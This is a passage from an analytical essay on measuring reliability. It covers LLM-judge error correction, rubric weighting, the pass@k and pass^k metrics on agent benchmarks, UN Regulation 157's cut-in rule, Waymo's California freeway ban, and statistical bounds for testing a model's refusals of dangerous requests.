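The judge's 84.4% accuracy isn't enough to correct the rates it reports, because the correction also depends on how many of the 3,145 checks were real violations. Suppose half were. The judge's errors then imply a sensitivity of about 0.78 and a specificity of about 0.91, and Sonnet's 73% with the short prompt becomes (0.73 + 0.91 − 1) / 0.69, or about 93%. If only 30% were violations, the same errors imply a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.85, and the corrected rate is 84%.

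Sonnet's 82% with the full prompt becomes 106% under the first assumption and 97% under the second. A rate above 100% is impossible, so either chance explains the excess or at least one assumption behind the 106% is wrong. The nine-point gain from the full prompt grows to 13 points under both assumptions, because an imperfect judge makes systems look more alike than they are.

Whether a judge's raw score is too high or too low depends on the true rate as well as on the judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw score is too high for systems with a true rate below 75% and too low for systems above it. Correcting the score requires human labels. They calculate that when this judge's observed rate is 30%, a tester needs about 200 labelled examples to get a 95% confidence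 interval less than ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited test data.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The denominator is their sum minus 1, so if the sum is 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points.

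A low failure rate can be almost meaningless if the judge misses most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer transactions that caught only about 20% of defect patterns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raises. The paper gives this range as a rough illustration. Its main point is that a reported rate near zero may only mean that the judge misses the defects.

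The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the real test as in the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is doubtful for SIT-Eval because the validation tutors broke rules on purpose, and a real tutor may break a rule more subtly, for example by hiding most of the answer inside a question.

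The judge may also score some tutors more generously than others. Sonnet graded its own replies, so Mussabayev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the two best tutors. Sonnet still won, by 84.3% to 79.0%, but the gap was narrower than in the main results, where it won by 82% to 73%.

One response to unreliable verdicts is to give them less weight. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reword each grading question six times and reduce the weight of criteria on which the judge's answers disagree. This improved agreement with human preferences on most of their tests. But it would be risky for grading a tutor, because the rules that are hardest to judge may also be the most important. In SIT-Eval, weighting by judge accuracy would give sympathy more weight than not giving away the answer.

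### When the criteria conflict

Even if we grade every rule correctly, we may not know which of two tutors is better. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example with equal weights, where a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct answer, Paris, because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. Splitting one quality into several overlapping criteria has a similar effect, because a response then gets credit for the same thing more than once. The paper proposes having a language model judge which criterion in each pair matters more, and deriving the weights from these comparisons. The weights then depend on the model's judgments, which may differ from the user's.

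*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that give no weights. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two options and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and stays within 12 words. Each response meets two of the four criteria. If A's two criteria carry 70% of the weight, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if B's carry 70%, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

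Judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues gave six models the exact results on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. The instructions also told them not to count which response won on more criteria. All six models handled the clear cases perfectly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the two responses, 577 of these choices stayed the same, and all of them favoured the response that won on more criteria.

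Models that reasoned step by step did far better, with two violations in 9,720 judgments. But models can't get a priority from reasoning if the rubric leaves it out. When GPT-6.1 Sol read the actual responses and the rubric didn't specify a trade-off, it failed to state the assumption behind its decision in 29.8% of 400 cases with a confirmed conflict.

They recommend naming a winner only if every permitted weighting of the criteria gives the same result. If the user needs a decision when weightings disagree, the evaluator should state the extra assumption used to reach it, and should check separately whether the results match human judgments. On one set of human ratings, adding partial assumptions about the trade-offs settled another 2.5% of comparisons. These new decisions disagreed with the human raters 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when one response was at least as good on every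 criterion.

We can apply the same test to the two best tutors. With the full prompt, Sonnet beats Gemini by 82% to 73% overall, but Gemini does better on four rules, including revealing nothing new (85% against 74%). Gemini comes out ahead if that rule carries more than half of the total weight and the other 11 rules share the rest equally. It also wins, by 87% to 82%, if the four rules on which it does better share all the weight equally. The winner therefore depends on the weights, and a school that picks Sonnet should state the ones it has assumed.

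## Serving the same customer again: once, usually or every time

The tutors' scores average over many different turns, so they don't show whether a tutor would handle the same turn correctly a second time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for this consistency by giving an agent the same request repeatedly and estimating the chance that it would succeed in eight out of eight attempts.

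### One request, many conversations

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with fixed instructions. The agent talks to the customer, reads and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's written policy. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64.

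In τ-bench, a model plays the customer and samples its replies at random, so the customer's wording changes from run to run. Repeated runs therefore include some of the rewording that would count as a change of situation in other tests.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, solved 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks on average. Its chance of solving a retail task in all eight runs was below 25%. An agent can also pass without following the policy, for example by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail average fell only to 56.8%, so it may have solved many of the tasks by common sense.

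Models now do far better on these tasks. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models routinely exceed 80% on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has reached 99.3% on telecom and 91.9% on retail, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail* rankings. Sierra has added harder tests, including one in which a bank's agent must search 698 documents for the rules it needs. The best model solved 25.5% of the banking tasks on a single attempt in March 2026 and 37.4% in May. Over the same period, the best model's chance of succeeding in all four runs rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. Speech is also harder than text. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 solved 85% of 278 tasks by text, while voice agents solved 31–51% with clean audio.

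### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Programmers used it first, because they can generate several versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

For independent runs with response rate p, these are the two formulas we used earlier:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

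In terms of the earlier readings, pass@k is an existential reading over runs, and pass^k is a universal reading limited to k runs. The limit matters because an agent with p = 0.9 has a 73% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs, but only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20.

A benchmark then averages over its tasks, so its pass^k score is Σ w(s) p(s)^k. This combines a universal reading of runs with an average reading of situations. When k > 1, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task therefore scores lower than one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest.

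| Measure | 80% on every task | Always on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success expected in eight runs (pass@8) | almost 100% | 80% |
| Tasks on which the agent usually succeeds (p above one half) | 100% | 80% |
| Success in all eight runs (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |

The first agent is better if one success is enough or if it only has to succeed usually, but the second is far better if every attempt has to succeed.

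For any agent with an average success rate of m, pass^k lies between m^k, when all tasks have the same rate, and m, when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. With GPT-4o's average of 61.2% on retail, pass^8 could be anywhere from 2% to 61%. It was actually just under 25%, so GPT-4o's successes were partly concentrated on tasks it could solve reliably.

### Eight successes in ten runs

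A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from c successes in n runs. The simplest estimate of pass^k is the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k, which uses the observed rate in place of p. Yao and colleagues instead use C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Their estimate is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Their estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), or one minus the share of groups in which every run failed.

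Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and we want to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. It is higher because it effectively draws eight times from the ten recorded runs and can draw the same success more than once, which, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, isn't equivalent to observing a new run.

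We can compare the two estimates by assuming that p really is 0.8 and working out what ten runs might show.

| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | C(c,8)/C(10,8) | Plug-in (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |
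| Standard deviation | | 30 points | 29 points |

The true pass^8 is 16.8%. Yao and colleagues use an unbiased estimate, which averages 16.8% over many tests. The plug-in estimate averages 28.7%, because when a rate is raised to the eighth power, lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. But the unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single test. Here it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and it varies slightly more than the plug-in estimate. With exactly eight successes, the plug-in estimate equals the true value, while the unbiased estimate is 2.2%.

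Neither estimate is precise after ten runs. With eight successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.49 to 0.94, so pass^8 could be anything from 0.3% to 63%. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the two estimates are much closer, at 15.6% and 16.8%, but the interval for pass^8 still runs from 6.5% to 32%.

The unbiased estimate is more useful for a whole benchmark, because averaging over tasks reduces random error but not bias. If all 115 retail tasks had a rate of 0.8 and a tester ran each one ten times, the unbiased estimate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, while the plug-in estimate would still be about 12 points too high.

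*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example of eight successes in ten to conclude that there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. It treats an estimate from ten runs as the true probability, which would be 16.8% if p were 0.8. Eight users would also rarely make the same request. If each request is random, the chance of serving all eight users correctly is m^8, which is lower than pass^8 whenever the success rate differs between tasks.

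In their experiment, an agent checked refund eligibility 16 times for each of several simulated personalities, and its pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. These values correspond to 14 and 15 successes, so the apparent difference between personalities comes from a single run.

### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks, and ran each model 20 times on every task. The tasks cover retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every run of a task starts with the same records and opening request. The simulated customer is cooperative but reveals further facts only when the agent asks. An agent passes a run only if it makes all the required changes to the records and no others. In 30 tasks, its final reply must also meet certain requirements.

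| Model | Average success rate | All 20 runs succeed (pass^20) | Chance of 19 more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average but by 30 points on pass^20. The last column is pass^20 divided by the average, which estimates the chance that if one run of a randomly chosen task succeeds, another 19 would too. A successful demonstration is therefore much better evidence of consistent performance for Claude Opus 5 than for the other two models.

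Each task was run 20 times, so pass^20 is the share of tasks on which a model succeeded every time. Qwen succeeded every time on about 11% of tasks, never on another 11%, and in some runs but not others on the remaining 78%.

These figures are for repeats of one task. If Claude Opus 5 served 20 different customers in a row, each with a random task, its chance of succeeding every time would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. A company that mistook pass^20 for this chance would expect nearly half of such sequences to go perfectly.

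A perfect record doesn't prove perfect reliability, since an agent with p = 0.95 has a 36% chance of 20 successes in a row. Conversely, if the simulated customer's mistakes ruin 2% of runs, even a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 67%. Li and colleagues had two language models check whether 19,390 messages from simulated customers stayed grounded in the task. Human reviewers largely agreed with the models' approvals but much less often with their flags.

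In Thinkingbox, about 80% of failed runs, on average across models, involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool problem, such as an error message or an unsuccessful search. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Claw-Eval* by causing errors and delays in up to 60% of tool calls. Agents could still usually complete a task at least once in three attempts (pass@3 hardly changed), but they completed it all three times less often (pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points).

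### Differences between tasks and between runs

Thinkingbox produces 10,140 runs per model, but they cover only 507 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show how to account for this with a hierarchical model, which separates business areas, tasks within an area and runs of a task. Suppose a tester runs M tasks N times each. Let v be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and let q be the average of p(s)(1 − p(s)), the variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the average score is then

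v/M + q/(MN).

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks whose success rates are random numbers between 0 and 1. After 20 runs of each task, the average success rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Wrongly treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points and narrow the 95% interval from 34%–63% to 43%–53%. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points, because another 20 tasks might be easier or harder.

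A tester who wants an accurate average should therefore usually add tasks before adding runs. Four hundred different tasks with one run each would give a standard error of about 2.5 points. But with only one run per task, the tester can't estimate pass^2, let alone pass^20.

The standard error also depends on whether the tester wants to know about these tasks or about future requests. If a company will only use its agent for the 20 tasks in the example, the differences between tasks don't add uncertainty, and the standard error is about 2 points. For future requests, the formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the requests the agent will receive. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks instead of drawing them at random, and repeating the tasks can't correct an unrepresentative choice.

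Averages can also hide differences between business areas and between tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have similar overall scores on Thinkingbox, at 66.5% and 65.4%, each with a standard error of nearly two points, but GPT-5.4 leads by 68% to 50% on travel bookings. Results vary even more on individual tasks. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised Qwen's overall average by about 9 points, but its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since only 164 were statistically significant when Milletarì and Kundu tested each task separately. Still, a company should check the tasks its customers bring most often before it switches to the trained model.

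Rabanser and colleagues measure variation between runs directly. They tested 15 models five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, and safety. Their measure of consistent outcomes, the average of (2p(s) − 1)², can also be written as

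1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2).

The score therefore depends only on how much success drops between one run and two. On the group's online dashboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 80.8% accuracy scores 0.65 and one with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, because failing every time also counts as consistent. We calculate from these figures that pass^2 is about 72% for the first agent and 24% for the second.

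The consistency score has the same kind of bias as the plug-in estimate of pass^k. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs per task. This makes small differences between inconsistent agents hard to interpret.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled deliberate tool faults well. This seems to conflict with the results from Claw-Eval, but Rabanser and colleagues used a lower fault rate, of 20%, and compared average accuracy with and without faults. An average can stay fairly stable while success in every run becomes less likely.

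### Retries, single attempts and irreversible actions

Pass@k suits a task that an agent can retry safely, if there is a way to recognise a correct result. Software with good tests often meets both conditions, but a customer-service task may meet neither. A failed attempt can change an order or send money, which has no lasting effect in Thinkingbox only because it resets the records before each run. Many of its failed runs ended normally after the agent made valid changes to the records, so a checker that looked only for error messages would have missed those failures.

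An imperfect checker makes pass@k misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs, and the checker accepts every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing a correct result that the checker accepts and a 9% chance of producing a wrong result that it accepts. If the agent retries until the checker accepts something, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, but the accepted result is correct only 53% of the time.

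If each customer asks once and the company can correct mistakes later, the average success rate is the most useful figure. It shows what share of customers will need help, as long as the tester weights each kind of request by how often it occurs.

The "usually" reading fits an agent that drafts replies for staff to approve. Staff might use it for the kinds of request where it succeeds at least 80% of the time, and write the other replies themselves. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts without human review.

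Irreversible actions need a universal reading, and the company should base k on how often the situation will arise. Suppose it receives the same improper refund request 20 times a week and wants at least a 90% chance of a week without a payout. If p is the probability that the agent declines a single request, then p^20 must be at least 0.9, which requires p to be at least 99.5%. Twenty test runs can't confirm a rate that high, because an agent that fails once in 200 runs would probably pass them all.

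A customer who keeps asking for a refund the agent should decline needs only one mistaken approval. The chance of getting one within k attempts is the customer's pass@k for obtaining the refund, which equals 1 minus the agent's pass^k for declining it.

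## A car cuts in: a legal rule for every case within stated limits

Nobody can undo a car crash either, so a universal reading also suits road vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses this reading for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane without the driver's help. Drivers may activate these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Whenever another car moves into the lane ahead and three conditions hold, the system "shall avoid a collision with a cutting-in vehicle", with no allowance for occasional failures.

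The original version took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to *UN R157*, a version history on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. UN delegates adopted a supplement in June 2025, but it concerns lane changes and the system's status, not cut-ins, according to the same history.

### Speed, warning and distance

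The rule applies only if the other car is slower than the automated car and keeps a steady forward speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. If the automated car is travelling at 120 km/h and the other car at 60 km/h, their relative speed is 60 km/h.

The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it enters the lane. The car counts as entering when its nearest front tyre passes a line 30 cm beyond the lane marking.

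The last condition concerns the time to collision at that same moment. This is the gap between the two cars divided by their relative speed, or how long they would take to touch if neither changed speed. It must satisfy

time to collision > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

A relative speed of 60 km/h is 16.67 metres per second. Dividing by 12 gives 1.39 seconds, and adding 0.35 gives 1.74 seconds, or a gap of 29 metres at that speed.

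The formula comes from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² covers v²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap while it loses a relative speed of v. Dividing that distance by v gives a time of v/(2 × 6). The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. A system that brakes this hard after this delay will match the other car's speed just before the two touch.

| Relative speed | Time to collision must exceed | Gap at that moment |
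|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 49 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.66 s | 74 m |

### A narrow "if" and a strict "then"

The rule can be universal because its conditions exclude situations in which even good brakes couldn't prevent a crash. Martin's complaint about unlisted exceptions doesn't apply here, because the regulation defines its exceptions in metres and seconds. After a crash, an investigator with good recordings can work out whether the three conditions held, and the manufacturer can't add a fourth to excuse its system.

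But none of the three conditions covers the road surface. If a wet or icy road allowed braking at only 3 m/s², the system would need 3.1 seconds at a relative speed of 60 km/h, so a cut-in at two seconds could meet all three conditions and still end in a collision. Other paragraphs of the regulation deal with this indirectly. The system must adapt its speed to the conditions, and it may become active only where the environment allows it to operate. If it slows down enough to cut the relative speed to 30 km/h, it needs only 1.74 seconds even on the slippery road. Avoiding hard cases in this way makes the road safer, whereas a maths tutor that did so would only improve its score.

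### When the other car cuts in too close

Suppose the other car enters the lane with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds at the same relative speed of 60 km/h. The rule no longer requires the system to avoid a collision, but Regulation No. 157 still prohibits it from switching itself off or unreasonably changing its control strategy. The system must also reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

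With the 20-metre gap in this example, a system that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds would still hit the other car, but at a relative speed of about 37 km/h. A system that did not brake would hit it at 60 km/h. The crash alone doesn't show a violation, so a grader has to examine what the system did before it.

The regulation offers two computer models as guidance for deciding which crashes a competent and careful driver could prevent. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the crash counts as preventable.

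The driver in the first model can only brake. The driver notices a cut-in once the centre of the other car is more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds more to reach their full force of about 7.6 m/s². If the driver is going 60 km/h faster than the other car, the gap shrinks by about 42 metres between the moment the driver notices the cut-in and the moment the two speeds match.

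By comparison, the gap at the numerical limit is 29 metres when the other car enters the lane. It is 41 metres 0.72 seconds earlier, when the car's sideways movement first has to be visible. A model driver who noticed the movement immediately would fall about a metre short. So at this speed, the formula requires slightly more than the first model can achieve.

The driver in the second model anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² while the gap is uncomfortable and up to 6 m/s² when it becomes critical. This driver brakes earlier but less hard, so a borderline crash may count as preventable under one model but not the other. The regulation permits the use of either model.

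Both models describe a driver who is always paying attention, a higher standard than the average driver meets. They set a minimum, and under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes the simulated driver couldn't.

### Testing more scenes than anyone can run

Even a rough test grid for cut-ins has 3,000 scenes if it covers ten relative speeds, ten gaps, five sideways speeds, three patterns of acceleration and two types of vehicle. Varying the weather or the curve of the road would add more. The authority that approves a vehicle can stage only a small share of these scenes on a track.

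The technical requirements in Regulation No. 157 are worded universally, so the pass and fail criteria come directly from them. An authority can pick any combination of speeds and distances that the system is meant to handle and work out the required result, without needing an answer key for each case, as a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks would. The manufacturer can't prepare for a known list of tests, because the authority chooses the parameters.

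The authority's tests must include cut-ins that the system can avoid and cut-ins that it can't. Some of the avoidable ones must be difficult, which under the first driver model means that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. The other vehicles must include motorcycles if suitable test targets are available, and some must accelerate or brake as they cut in. For unavoidable collisions, the manufacturer may use documents to show that the system wouldn't unreasonably switch strategy.

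Concentrating on difficult scenes makes sense if success in a hard scene implies success in easier ones. A system that brakes in time for a gap of 30 metres should also manage 40 metres at the same speeds. That inference is reasonable for braking but weaker for perception, since a system might handle every ordinary car but fail to recognise an unusual trailer. The track tests also have no required number of repetitions, so they reveal little about a system that fails once in 100 runs of the same scene.

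Other evidence has to fill these gaps. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenes that are difficult to stage, but they have to show that its results match physical tests. It can't replace the required track and road tests. Auditors examine the manufacturer's hazard analysis and its process for managing safety, and they spot-check whether engineers built what the documents describe. The authority also tests the car on public roads once it has passed on the track. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how the system performs in use, report critical incidents and update the vehicles where necessary.

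In the audit, the manufacturer must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any single safety-relevant scenario.

None of this proves that the system will avoid a collision in every case within the limits. The regulation's description of approval reflects this, since the authority accepts the "residual level of risk" based on the documents, audits and tests. So although the cut-in rule allows no failures within the limits, the authority can approve a vehicle that has some risk of failing, and the regulation doesn't give a number for how much risk is acceptable.

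### From a formula to a safety case

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, explains that they cover automation Levels 3 to 5, from cars that still need a driver on standby to cars that need none.

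Neither instrument changes national law immediately. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. The other instrument belongs to a separate treaty, whose members include the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each member has to begin its own process for bringing that instrument into national law.

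The new rules rely much less on numerical limits. A manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no single "bright-line performance metric". In minutes included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that both drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

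Testing remains part of the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Bennett Jones adds that the systems are not allowed to modify themselves by learning as they drive. Such learning could make earlier test results out of date.

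A driverless taxi meets many situations on city streets that nobody has reduced to a formula, so a broad safety argument suits it better. Even the basic terms of such an argument can be hard to define. According to the minutes, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", which led some experts to question whether a car should have to respond to insects. The drafts already list animal behaviours among the things a system may encounter, and the experts agreed to explore the proposal further.

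But a safety case is harder to grade. Two engineers who apply the cut-in formula to the same recording should get the same result, whereas two assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Manufacturers may also measure themselves against different drivers, because proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no approach would count as better by default. One company could use a simulated driver and another could use data on real drivers, so "at least as safe" might not mean the same thing for both.

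Regulation No. 157 continues alongside the new rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a July industry proposal for another supplement to it. A manufacturer could also use the cut-in formula as one claim within a wider safety case. Assessors could then check cut-ins against the formula and use their judgement for the rest of the case.

### 82% fewer injury crashes, and a ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, averaged over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Yet on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred those cars from the state's freeways. The DMV found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction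 zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them.

The two facts are compatible. The 82% figure is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the mix of trips the cars have actually made. It weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a rare situation hardly affects it. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, only 0.1 of them in freeway construction zones, and Waymo's cars had 18. If Waymo's cars crashed in those zones 20 times as often as people do, they would have about two crashes there. Their total would rise from 18 to about 20, and Waymo could still report 80% fewer injury crashes.

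The incidents in California may not have affected the figure even that much. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries, and a count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone. The comparison is also with human drivers in general, presumably including tired and distracted ones. Outperforming them doesn't by itself show that a car meets the UN standard of a competent and careful driver, although an 82% reduction is a large margin.

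The incidents refute the claim that Waymo's cars always stay out of closed construction zones. The problem also recurred, and cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, so a regulator has good reason to act before someone gets hurt. But we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. The incidents also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways as a whole, or that they are unsafe on city streets.

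The DMV's response fits a failure concentrated in one kind of situation. It barred the cars from freeways but let them stay on city streets, and the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then went further than the order required and stopped freeway trips nationwide. That affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

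Regulation No. 157 doesn't apply in California, but it lists road construction among the events that require the system to hand control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must stop the car. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it needs its own rule for the closure.

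## Refusing dangerous requests: from a small test to a billion queries

Waymo's crash figures cover more than 270 million miles of real driving. A company about to release a language model has much less evidence. Its tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send the released model billions a day.

One criterion such tests have to grade is "if asked for dangerous information, the model would refuse". People usually mean that the model would refuse every such request, since even one usable answer about a chemical weapon could do great harm. A single failure refutes the criterion on that reading, but it is less obvious what to conclude from a test without failures.

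### Three thousand refusals in a row

Let f be the probability that the model gives dangerous information in a randomly chosen run. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs produce no failures is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

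f ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of this size would contain at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same reasoning at OpenAI. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.

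| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

So 3,000 refusals in a row are compatible with anything from zero to a million failures in a billion similar queries, because 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a model refuses 3,000 out of 3,000 requests of each of ten equally common kinds. Averaging the ten limits gives 0.1%, but pooling all 30,000 refusals gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the overall failure rate.

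The limit also depends on how the tester chose the queries. Three thousand runs could mean 3,000 queries with one run each, or 30 queries with 100 runs each. If the model always fails on 5% of queries, a random set of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of those queries, and repeating the set wouldn't reveal the failures. Even with 3,000 different queries, the limit applies to the average failure rate, so the model could still fail every time on a few queries that the test missed.

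Above all, the calculation assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the requests users will make. A company can approximate such a sample with past conversations, but those won't include requests that people haven't thought of yet.

The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this number under three definitions, each time multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The narrowest definition counts only harmful replies, the next adds other replies that aren't refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish.

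### Extending the line

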